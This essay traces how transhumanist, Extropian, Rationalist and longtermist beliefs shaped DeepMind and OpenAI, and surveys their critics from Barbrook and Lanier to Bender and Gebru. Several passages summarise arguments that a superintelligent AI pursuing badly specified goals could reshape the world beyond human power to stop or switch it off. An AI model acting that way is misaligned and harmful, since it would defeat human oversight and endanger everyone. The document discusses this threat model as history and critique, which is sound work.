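# Critiques of Transhumanist and Techno-Utopian Beliefs in AI Research and Policy

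## The beliefs and how they reached the AI laboratories, 1988 to 2015

Several of the world's best-funded companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks a human can. Some of their founders, funders and staff believe that machines smarter than humans could end death and scarcity and carry intelligence into space. Some believe the same machines could kill everyone, and many believe both. Critics from different camps argue that these beliefs, which took shape among small groups of futurists in the 1990s, drive the race to build AGI and influence which dangers governments take seriously.

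The critics start by asking why anyone set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021, asks on its web page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, "How did AGI come to be a dominant goal in AI?" The philosopher Émile P. Torres asks in a reference entry, *TESCREAL*, who founded the AGI companies and why. Gebru and Torres answer by pointing to seven ideologies whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Whether the seven make up one movement is disputed.

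The pursuit of general-purpose AI can be explained without ideology. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI, holds that the field always aimed for general-purpose AI rather than narrow systems such as programs that play Go. Alan Turing was asking whether machines could think in 1950, with no movement behind him. This makes it hard to derive the whole project from transhumanism, but it does not fully explain what happened later. By the 1990s, after decades of failed forecasts, most AI researchers worked on narrow problems, and those who still planned publicly for human-level machines often also hoped to avoid death.

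Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* points out that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The phrase dates from 1997 but spread in the 2000s through the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, after a younger colleague, Shane Legg, suggested it to him. Superintelligence is a stronger notion, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all tasks.

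### The seven ideologies

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to move beyond their present limits, including death. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom credits the biologist Julian Huxley with what seems to be the first use of the word, in 1957, and Max More, a Briton who had moved to California, with the first definition in its modern sense. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Its central text is the *Transhumanist Declaration*, which, as *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) notes, advocates "the well-being of all sentience", including artificial minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, makes a short moral case for transhumanism. Nearly everyone agrees that life is good and death is bad for a child, and he asks why that should change at some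 later age. Bostrom writes in *Transhumanist Values* that transhumanism "does not entail technological optimism", because people could misuse the technologies it promotes.

Extropianism is More's version of transhumanism. He and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, using "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) lists an indefinite lifespan and "expanding into the universe and advancing without end" among the movement's aims. He also writes that Extropians avoid utopian plans, by which he means fixed blueprints that experts impose by force, and he rejects these at length. His text is still utopian if the word covers any promise of a radically better world.

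Singularitarianism takes its name from the Singularity, a moment of runaway change that many futurists expect from smarter-than-human machines. The idea's best-known form comes from Vinge (1993), *The Singularity*, in which Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". A man who called himself Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian", according to steven0461, Trenor and Sotala (2013), in *Singularitarianism*. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, then narrowed it to people who think that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and work to bring it about, which excludes those who merely expect the Singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) reached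 a far larger public, used the word more loosely, for anyone who has understood the Singularity and thought through what it means for their own life.

Cosmism has the oldest roots. In nineteenth-century Russia, the librarian Nikolai Fyodorov taught that humanity's common task was to raise the dead through science and settle space. The modern version is mainly Goertzel's. In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), he anticipates people merging with their technology, uploading their minds and spreading to the stars.

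The Rationalists are the community that grew around essays Yudkowsky began publishing in 2006 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and then around the forum LessWrong, which opened in 2009. The essays, known as the Sequences, teach readers to spot their own biases, and to treat beliefs as probabilities and revise them as they get new evidence. Yudkowsky wrote them in large part to get people to think clearly about AI.

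Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to choose how to do the most good. A group around the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill chose the name in 2011, and MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* (2015) is the standard introduction. The movement's early recommendations included malaria nets. Later that decade, the same Oxford circle developed longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because most people who will ever live may live then. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) explain it for general readers.

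Longtermists worry above all about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which the World Transhumanist Association had started as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. For the paper's first readers, "humanity's potential" included becoming something more than human.

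### The Extropian mailing list

In the 1990s, much of this discussion took place among people who knew one another, mostly by email. The Extropy Institute held conferences, but Bostrom thinks its mailing list may have mattered more, and says many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. The movement looked like a subculture to outsiders. A profile in the Ottawa Citizen (1995) described a mix of Friedrich Hayek's economics, Ayn Rand's novels, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), special handshakes and the greeting "Upward and Outward!"

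The evidence for who took part is strongest for Yudkowsky and Bostrom, whose messages survive. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced two web pages to the list on 18 November 1996, when he was seventeen. Bostrom (1997), in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, told the list that he was about to meet Pearce to plan a British transhumanist association, a few months before the two launched the international one. Bostrom recalls that Hanson, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the cryptographer Hal Finney were among the more thoughtful regulars. In a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, More also names Bostrom and Yudkowsky as participants and says that most of current transhumanism grew from the Extropians.

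The evidence that Hans Moravec belonged to the Extropians is weaker. Moravec, a Carnegie Mellon roboticist, wrote *Mind Children* (1988), and *The History of AI Rights Research* lists him with Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among those who predicted that machines would overtake human intelligence early in the twenty-first century. The Extropians cite him often, so he clearly influenced them. But Bostrom does not name him as a regular, and he does not appear even in the generous list of members that *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* copies from Wikipedia, which includes Minsky and Julian Assange.

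Members of the list disagreed with one another. When Bostrom wrote that Extropians were transhumanists who also favoured something like anarcho-capitalism, More objected. The next day, in his second message of the thread, Bostrom (1997) apologised for the mistake. He then asked More whether someone could be an Extropian while believing that only a worldwide dictatorship could prevent a nanotechnological disaster from ending life on earth. Bostrom was not endorsing that belief, but the question shows that he was thinking about extinction, and what one might do to avoid it, in 1997. Members also disagreed about the Singularity. Hanson ran a debate on it in September 1998, pressed Vinge for reasons to expect very fast change, and came away dissatisfied. Vinge himself thought the second most likely outcome was that no Singularity would happen, because programmers would never learn to manage software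 of the necessary complexity.

### From paradise to extinction

In 1996 Yudkowsky advertised a page to the list that offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" On 1 January 2000 he published a strategy, *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), in which he promised to spend his life making that future real. In the covering message, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he wrote that open-source AI development would spark an AI industry and gave a target date of 2010. That July he and two backers created the Singularity Institute to pursue the goal.

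His optimism rested on an argument about morality. If some things really are good, a mind far better than ours at finding the truth should discover what they are and act on that knowledge. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, as revised in April 2001, Yudkowsky recalls having once been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". The result he hoped for was "the true Utopia", endless growth for every human being. He also admitted the possibility that the machines would have no particular reason to be fond of us and people would get "broken up into spare atoms", and added that the machines might in that case be right.

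By then he had begun to treat kindness in a machine as something its designers must put there. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, asks whether an artificial mind will act in ways that are "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile", and proposes a design meant to make it safe and helpful. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates the real break with his earlier views to late 2002. He saw then that his 1997 proposals would have killed him and everybody else, insofar as they would have done anything. He had known that extinction was possible, but he writes that he had no gut feeling that "Nature was allowed to kill me". He had believed that if humanity survived long enough, the Singularity would come and would be too smart to go wrong.

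The new argument in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* is that a powerful machine could end up pursuing any of an enormous number of goals, only a few of which leave room for human beings. A designer who goes ahead without knowing how to give the machine one of those few goals is therefore risking everyone's life at very long odds. The essay is a memoir written six years after the event, and its author had a reason to tell the story well, but the documents of 1996 to 2001 support him on the main point.

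Yudkowsky still accepted an argument that the statistician I. J. Good had published in 1965. Good reasoned that a machine better than every human at all intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarised the rest of the Singularity Institute's reasoning in his 2012 review, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute held that an AGI would probably try to maximise some measure of value, that it would be able to reshape the world to that end, and that people could not stop it. The outcome would therefore depend on whether its goals were reasonably compatible with human goals. Karnofsky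 was not persuaded, and declined to recommend the institute to donors.

Someone who expects AGI to bring paradise can accept nearly every step of that argument. The two sides disagree about what goals a very intelligent machine would have and how hard it is to choose them in advance. They agree that those goals will determine the future, so human politics, economics and medicine matter little except as they affect how the machine turns out. Torres, in Truthdig's *Go West, Weird Man*, can therefore put those who expect doom and those who want to accelerate AI development in a single camp, because both consider AGI perhaps the most important invention in cosmic history. This shared belief also explains how a person can fear AGI more than anything else and still want to be the one who builds it.

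### DeepMind

In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, Shane Legg objected to the plan of making AI friendly before making it powerful. He thought solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who waited for the solution was unlikely to build it first. Another commenter replied that building AGI sooner was pointless unless you knew your plan would lead to a good outcome. Yudkowsky had anticipated this exchange in the essay, where he wrote that AGI researchers were much more frightened of being beaten by a rival than of making a mistake themselves.

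In 2010 Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He is almost certainly the man who wrote the comment, though this is inferred from the name. Legg had worked for Goertzel around 2000, finished a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* in 2008, and received a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch.

The money came through the same circle. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, gave the Singularity Institute more than a million dollars and helped launch its Singularity Summits, public conferences that ran from 2006 to 2012. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the 2010 summit. Hassabis has since told interviewers that he went to meet Thiel and talked to him about chess. Thiel's fund became DeepMind's first large backer, and Elon Musk also invested. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for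 a reported $400 million or more. Thiel has since turned on Yudkowsky, whom he once supported. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports a lecture in which Thiel gave Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples of what a modern Antichrist would be like.

### Puerto Rico and OpenAI

During 2014 the fear of superintelligence spread beyond this circle. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller that summer. The bibliography of *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists an April newspaper article by the physicist Stephen Hawking and others against complacency about superintelligent machines, and a report of Musk's remark in October that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with existential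 risk, held a private conference in Puerto Rico. It then issued an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and Musk gave $10 million for such research.

The institute published a group photograph of the conference. It shows four veterans of the Extropian list (Bostrom, Hanson, Sandberg and Yudkowsky) and Vinge, along with DeepMind's three founders and Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI that December. The photograph proves only that they attended, but it illustrates how close transhumanists and the founders of AI laboratories had become.

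Sam Altman's statements also give evidence of why OpenAI was founded. In May 2015 Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that somebody other than Google should do it first. The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Legg had made the same point about who arrives first, and Altman was now applying it to Legg's employer. Thiel was among those who pledged money to OpenAI. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning against such projects, did not welcome the credit.

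Torres goes further, writing in Truthdig that DeepMind, OpenAI and their later rivals Anthropic and xAI "directly emerged out of the TESCREAL movement". For the first two companies, the record shows that people from the transhumanist milieu supplied early money, introductions, much of the vocabulary and the argument for hurrying. More makes a similar point ruefully in his comment on Roots of Progress, where he says his institute struggled before Silicon Valley "gave millions to organizations that grew out of our movement". The claim that the companies would not exist without these beliefs is a less certain inference. Hassabis had wanted to build thinking machines since he was a teenage games programmer, and Google had reason to value a laboratory whose software taught itself to play Atari games, whether or not it believed in the Singularity.

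### AI safety and AI ethics

The Puerto Rico conference did much to turn a fringe worry into a research field. AI safety here means the community that formed around preventing catastrophes from advanced AI. Its founding problem, which Yudkowsky posed in 2001, is how to build a mind more capable than ours that does what is good for us. In 2015 its researchers were mostly mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists, many with ties to the Rationalists or effective altruism. They had to reason about machines that did not yet exist.

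AI ethics has different origins. Its researchers study discrimination, exploitation and other harms of AI systems in use. They come from law, sociology and the study of technology in society as well as computer science. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published a standard analysis of bias in computer systems in 1996. In 2013, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that a web search for a name more common among Black Americans was more likely to bring up an advertisement suggesting an arrest record. The first workshop on fairness and accountability in machine learning met in 2014, a few weeks before the Puerto Rico conference, and most of the people who attended were different. Gebru belongs to this tradition, which is reflected in DAIR's objection to systems that "harm marginalized groups and centralize power" while their makers talk about safety and the good of humanity.

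Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety tend to ask different questions about the same program, such as one that sorts job applications. An ethics researcher asks whom it rejects, who labelled its training data and for what wage, and whether rejected applicants can appeal. She can answer these questions by auditing the program this year. A safety researcher is more likely to examine how the program's makers specified its goal, and to ask what would happen if a vastly more capable system pursued a goal that was just as badly specified and nobody could switch it off.

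## Early critics of salvation through technology, 1995 to 2014

In the spring of 1995 Andy Cameron, who taught new media at the University of Westminster in London, handed his colleague Richard Barbrook an issue of the San Francisco magazine *Wired*. As Barbrook recalls in *The Internet Revolution* (2015), Cameron complained that people in England who opposed selling off the National Health Service would accept any free-market idea if it concerned the internet. The essay they wrote over the next few weeks attacked *Wired* and, in passing, the Extropians.

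### Technology in place of politics

In *The Californian Ideology*, Barbrook and Cameron (1995) attributed the shared view of the future held by hippies and free-market conservatives, who had been enemies in 1960s California, to technological determinism, the belief that new technology pushes society in a fixed direction whatever people decide. The hippies' heirs expected computers to create an "electronic agora" where everyone could speak without censorship, while conservatives such as Newt Gingrich expected an electronic market where everyone could trade without state interference. Because both groups believed that technology would bring freedom anyway, they didn't have to argue about which kind of freedom they wanted or organise to get it.

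Barbrook and Cameron pointed out that the American government had paid for most of the internet's first twenty years, and that IBM built its first programmable digital computer because the Defense Department asked for one. In France, the state telephone company launched an online network called Minitel in 1981 and gave the terminals away. This history is strong evidence against the claim that entrepreneurs built the industry alone, but much weaker evidence against the idea that computers would transform society, which Barbrook and Cameron largely shared.

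In a longer version of their essay for the mailing list nettime, Barbrook and Cameron criticised the "Extropian cult", whose members, they wrote, fantasised about leaving the flesh behind and becoming living machines. They saw this as an extreme form of class privilege, in which the rich would have immortality and the poor would not. They explained the search for artificial intelligence as a wish for the Golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, a strong slave who would never rebel. Their evidence comes largely from science fiction and tells us little about why actual researchers entered the field. Their point that somebody has to build and maintain the machines is better supported, and AI ethics researchers now say something similar about the people who label training data.

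Louis Rossetto, who ran *Wired*, said *The Californian Ideology* showed "a profound ignorance of economics", according to an archived Wikipedia entry on the essay. The journalist Gary Kamiya accepted much of the essay but not its attempt to tie high-tech libertarianism to racism. Barbrook, who co-wrote it, later conceded that *Wired* had one argument no essay could discredit, namely that the internet was being built on the West Coast. The Silicon Valley venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has since accepted the label, telling the *New York Times* that the Californian ideology was "real and correct", as quoted in *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well* (Schneider, 2025).

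Critics accused transhumanists of escaping from politics, and some transhumanists had been saying something similar about themselves since the 1970s. Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, discusses the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030 because he hoped to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030. In 1973 Esfandiary dismissed both left and right because they accepted the basic human predicament and merely tried to improve life within it. Other transhumanists remained political. The sociologist James Hughes, for example, wants governments to make enhancement available to everyone. The criticism therefore fits the movement's libertarian wing much better than it fits Hughes.

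### Jaron Lanier's bet

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, objected from inside the industry. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) gave the name "cybernetic totalism" to a set of beliefs he often met among his friends. They thought that patterns of information were the best way to understand reality, that people were no more than such patterns, and that subjective experience was unreal or didn't matter. They also thought that something like Darwinian evolution explained all creativity, and that software would improve along with the speed of computers. The most dramatic belief was that computers would soon take command of matter and life, perhaps around 2020, after which being human would be impossible or unrecognisable. In *A harrumph at the Singularity*, Fehlinger (2000) told fellow members of the Extropian list that Lanier was criticising "Singularitarian thinking (as it is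 known around here)".

Only one of Lanier's two arguments depends on what computers can do. The other is about responsibility. Turing had proposed that if a judge cannot tell a machine from a person in conversation, we should consider the machine intelligent. Lanier replied that the judge might have become stupider. His example was Americans who borrow money they don't need in order to raise the credit scores a crude program gives them, and who then trust those scores. He thought that treating technology as autonomous was "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy", because it excuses the people who design, sell and obey the technology. One could make the same complaint about a very capable machine. It applies, for instance, to Altman's 2015 email, which assumed that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI.

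Lanier also predicted that, if the previous half century was any guide, computers would not become superintelligent engineers. He argued that software is brittle and gets worse as it grows. As an example, he said that his laptop had needed an hour to index his files ten years earlier, while his new, far faster one needed all night.

In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) called this "engineer's pessimism", the short-sightedness of people immersed in a hard problem. He recalled that in 1985, biochemists who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome did not believe that anyone would finish it in fifteen years. He also argued that neural networks and other self-organising methods could become more complex without the brittleness of hand-written rules. He expected affordable hardware to match the brain by 2020 and the software to follow around 2030.

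Kurzweil has been closer to the truth than Lanier, who was wrong that software would always be mediocre. Programs that learn from data now write software, and Schneider describes them as threatening programmers' jobs by 2025. Kurzweil was wrong about how this would happen, though, since he expected engineers to rely largely on copying the brain region by region.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Lanier had named as one of the sources of the creed, told him to "grow up and do some real criticism". Jacques Du Pasquier shared this with the Extropian list in 2002 and added that, in the same reply, Dennett called the hope of physical immortality any time soon a foolish fantasy. Dennett did think people were a kind of machine, so people can evidently hold that view without expecting technology to save them. An editor at the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology charity, objected on more personal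 grounds in *Jaron Lanier Takes On "Cybernetic Totalists"*. He recalled Lanier once telling him that his Extropianism was "contaminated by compassion and humility", and complained that Lanier still seemed to assume that posthumanists must hate humanity.

### The comparison with religion

Lanier called the belief in a coming takeover an eschatology, the theological term for a doctrine of last things. Kurzweil's reply gave this description some support. He called his view "neither utopian nor dystopian", but he also wrote that evolution moves towards greater intelligence, beauty and love, that people have described God as having these qualities to an infinite degree, and that evolution is therefore moving in a spiritual direction.

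The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that the hope of salvation through technology began in the early Middle Ages, when Christians came to see the practical arts as a way to recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost. He traced the idea from the monasteries through Francis Bacon and the Freemasons to the engineers of nuclear weapons, space flight and AI. He worried that people who expect technology to lift them out of the human condition take little interest in whether it meets ordinary human needs.

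Transhumanists tell their own history differently. Thomas (2024) points out in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* that they usually present themselves as heirs of the Enlightenment and also claim Bacon. Max More has even suggested replacing the Christian calendar with one that starts in the year Bacon published *Novum Organum*. Bacon was both a Christian and a champion of experiment, so his place in both histories does little to show which is right.

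Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison more exact in *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) by setting ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses beside popular books by AI researchers, chiefly Moravec's and Kurzweil's. The ancient texts include the Book of Revelation and two Jewish works, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, written in the decades after Rome destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem.

The ancient apocalyptic writers and their modern counterparts, Moravec and Kurzweil, start from a world that has gone wrong. In 4 Ezra, the narrator cannot understand why God lets his people suffer while their enemies prosper. Moravec and Kurzweil are frustrated by bodies that decay and brains that think slowly and forget. Both groups expect a break soon, brought about by God in the ancient texts and by the exponential growth of computing in the modern ones. The new world that follows is a heavenly Jerusalem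 in Revelation and a cosmos filled with machine intelligence in Moravec and Kurzweil. Human beings cannot live there as they are, so they need purified bodies. Paul promised the Corinthians that the dead would rise imperishable. In *Mind Children*, Moravec imagined a robot surgeon copying a brain into a computer, layer by layer, until the patient woke up in a machine.

Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) went further and claimed that beliefs about uploading result from pervasive Judaeo-Christian beliefs. The resemblance alone cannot establish this, because fear of death could have produced both sets of beliefs independently. Thomas begins his own history with the nearly four-thousand-year-old story of Gilgamesh, a king who seeks immortality. To prove that one set of beliefs came from the other, one would have to show where Moravec or Kurzweil got the apocalyptic pattern.

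In his book of the same year, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci studied these ideas in robotics laboratories and the online world Second Life. He argued that promises on this scale raised the standing of robotics and AI and helped researchers attract money. This is plausible but hard to check, since funders rarely record whether a popular book influenced them, and the agencies that paid for most academic robotics had ordinary military and industrial reasons. The best example is probably DeepMind, an example that came too late for the book. Its founders got their first large backer through the circle around the Singularity Summit, where people went to hear these forecasts.

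### How much the comparison proves

Gebru and Torres later took up the comparison with religion, as did the science writer Adam Becker. A forecast can resemble religion and still be true, but Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, reasons as if the resemblance showed it to be false. Thelot divides apocalyptic stories into six stages (a corrupt world, prophecy, tribulation, mortal danger, rescue and utopia), finds all six in warnings about superintelligence, and concludes that the warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy". One of Thelot's examples of a last-minute rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid. A real asteroid on course for Earth would also fit the six stages, and it would be a mistake to ignore it for that reason.

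Thelot's better argument is that predictions of the end of the world have always failed. Wikipedia lists more than 200 predicted dates. This record is a fair reason for initial scepticism, but it is weak evidence by itself, because nobody would survive to list a correct prediction and because most of the listed predictions rest on scripture. Critics still have to address arguments about what machines can do and what goals they will have on their merits.

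Some of the religious colouring also comes from observers. Fauria (2025), in *AI apocalypse?*, calls Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, "a modern-day prophet". Hinton is a computer scientist giving a warning, and a reporter could describe an epidemiologist the same way.

The comparison with religion is more useful as a question about motive. The political scientist Christopher Coenen, whom Thomas cites, suggested that transhumanist visions might express "displaced eschatological needs", left over after Darwin made religious accounts hard to believe. If someone badly needs a forecast to be true, their confidence in it is poor evidence, and outsiders should look at the reasons instead. The computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds tended to expect the technology just in time to save themselves. In 2012 Stuart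 Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found no such pattern. Both worked with institutes that took the danger from AI seriously, so they were not neutral, but the result counts against the simplest story about wishful thinking. They did find that predictions clustered 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made, which is a different reason to distrust them.

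The early record is mixed on what would change a believer's mind. Kurzweil put dates on his predictions, so anyone could check them. Yudkowsky gave up his most comforting belief, that superintelligence would automatically be good, but still believed it would decide everything. Hughes, a transhumanist, granted in a 2008 volume co-edited by Bostrom that millennial hopes and fears distort people's judgement of technology, and he urged his colleagues to watch for this bias in themselves. He did not conclude that the dangers were unreal. His approach seems right to me, and most believers have done less than it requires.

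### Bill Joy and Francis Fukuyama

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, believed the forecasts and was horrified by them, which is hard to explain if they were only a wish for heaven. He had met Kurzweil in 1998, and in April 2000 he published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were in one respect more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A bomb needs rare materials and a large industrial effort, and it explodes once, whereas an engineered germ or a self-copying machine could multiply, and a small group might be able to make one. Joy wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

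Lanier summarised Joy's fears in his manifesto but thought Joy had believed Kurzweil too readily, and joked that a Windows crash would probably save the species. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how people use technology, replied that Joy had left society out of his account. Public opposition had already slowed genetically modified food, for example, and they saw no reason to assume people would passively accept something worse. Kurzweil shared many of Joy's fears but rejected his remedy. In *The Singularity Is Near* he argued that a broad ban would require a totalitarian state and drive the work underground, where responsible scientists could not develop defences. Seely Brown and Duguid's reply gives some support to Joy's remedy, since a society that can slow modified crops might be able to slow other technologies. None of them could know in 2000 whether it could slow AI, which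 was easier to hide and promised larger profits.

The political theorist Francis Fukuyama worried less about extinction than about rights. In 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked several writers to name the world's most dangerous idea, and Fukuyama chose transhumanism. "The first victim of transhumanism might be equality," he wrote. He argued that liberal societies give everyone the same rights because they believe all people share a human essence that matters more than differences in colour, beauty or intelligence. If some people change that essence and become superior, they may claim superior rights, and those who can't afford to follow will have lost their basis for objecting. He added that our good and bad traits are so entangled that nobody knows what else would go if we removed one; without jealousy, he thought, there would be no love.

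Bostrom answered the same year. He held that Fukuyama's argument depended on three assumptions: that there is a human essence, that only beings who have it deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would destroy it. Evolution makes the first doubtful, since species have no fixed boundary and human beings are still changing. If Fukuyama meant something broader by essence, such as the capacity to act morally, an enhanced person would still have it. I think Bostrom wins this part of the argument, because a society can already give equal rights to people of very unequal abilities.

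This does not answer Fukuyama's fear about what powerful people would actually do. Lanier had a more concrete form of the same fear, that a rich minority would live almost forever while everyone else died at the usual age. Kurzweil told him that prices would fall until such technologies were nearly free, as had happened with information on the web. Bostrom advocated wide access to enhancement. Twenty years later, Thomas objected that transhumanists pay too little attention to the economy that would have to provide that access, in which the owners of a technology decide who gets it and at what price.

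## Longtermism, AI ethics and the first open conflict, 2015 to 2022

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky declined to recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. By 2016 he had changed his mind about the danger of AI and had far more money to direct, because he was running Open Philanthropy, which gave away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. That year Open Philanthropy made advanced AI one of its priorities and gave about $5.5 million to a new centre at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In 2017 it pledged $30 million to OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

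In the same years, AI ethics researchers and journalists were testing systems already in use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined a program that courts in Florida used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 24% of white defendants. Its maker replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Computer scientists then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can be fair by both measures, so somebody has to choose between them. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst misclassified about 35% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

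According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), AI safety treats getting AI to do what it should as a problem of control, while AI ethics treats it as a problem of justice. The two fields mostly ignored each other for several years.

### "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"

Language models, programs trained to predict text, grew quickly after 2018. Google's BERT, released that year, had 340 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether anyone had thought enough about the risks. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Gebru then co-led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the paper.

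"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" put environmental harm first. It cited a 2019 estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, when an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. It also asked who bears the harm, noting that people in the Maldives may lose their country to the sea while nobody was building large models in their language, Dhivehi. In April 2021 a group of Google researchers, including the company's head of AI, Jeff Dean, calculated that the actual search had emitted only about 3.2 tonnes. But the same group put GPT-3's training at about 552 tonnes, so the concern about scale was reasonable even though the 2019 estimate was far too high.

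The argument about data has held up better. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and surveys found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were under thirty. Filtering can skew the data further. Google researchers cleaned another large dataset by dropping any page that contained one of about 400 mostly sexual terms, which also removed pages where gay and transgender people wrote about their own lives. Bender and colleagues proposed that developers collect only as much text as they can afford to document, a rule that would have prevented GPT-3 if applied strictly.

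The paper's title comes from its argument that a language model learns from text alone, which has form but no link to the world or to anyone's intentions. The model therefore puts words together according to how they usually combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Readers supply the meaning, because people cannot help interpreting fluent language as if somebody meant it. This can do harm, as it did in 2017, when Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them" and Israeli police arrested him.

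Bender and colleagues concluded from this that researchers who built ever larger models to beat tests of understanding might be going "down the garden path". This part of their argument has held up least well. Systems that began as text predictors now write working software, and philosophers argue about the quality of their moral reasoning. A defender can say that developers now also train these systems on feedback and on the results of their actions, so the original argument does not strictly apply to them. The paper's point about accountability doesn't depend on whether a model understands what it writes, because either way nobody has vouched for the truth of the text.

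OpenAI had staked its future on the assumption that making models bigger was the way to AGI. The paper attacked that assumption, though it was not about extinction or effective altruism.

### Gebru's departure from Google

Google and Gebru disagree about how she left in December 2020. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed her email to colleagues and Dean's to his staff. Gebru wrote that she had sent the draft to more than thirty researchers and had told the public relations and policy staff about it before she began writing. Her manager's manager, she wrote, ordered her to retract it by 27 November at a meeting called with a few hours' notice. She said she could hear the criticisms only when her manager read them aloud from a confidential document, and nobody would tell her who had written them.

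Dean wrote that Google required two weeks to review a paper, that the authors had shared this one a day before the deadline, and that they had submitted it without waiting for comments. Reviewers then found that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found that the draft had 128 references and mentioned some of this work, but argued that it did not cover enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

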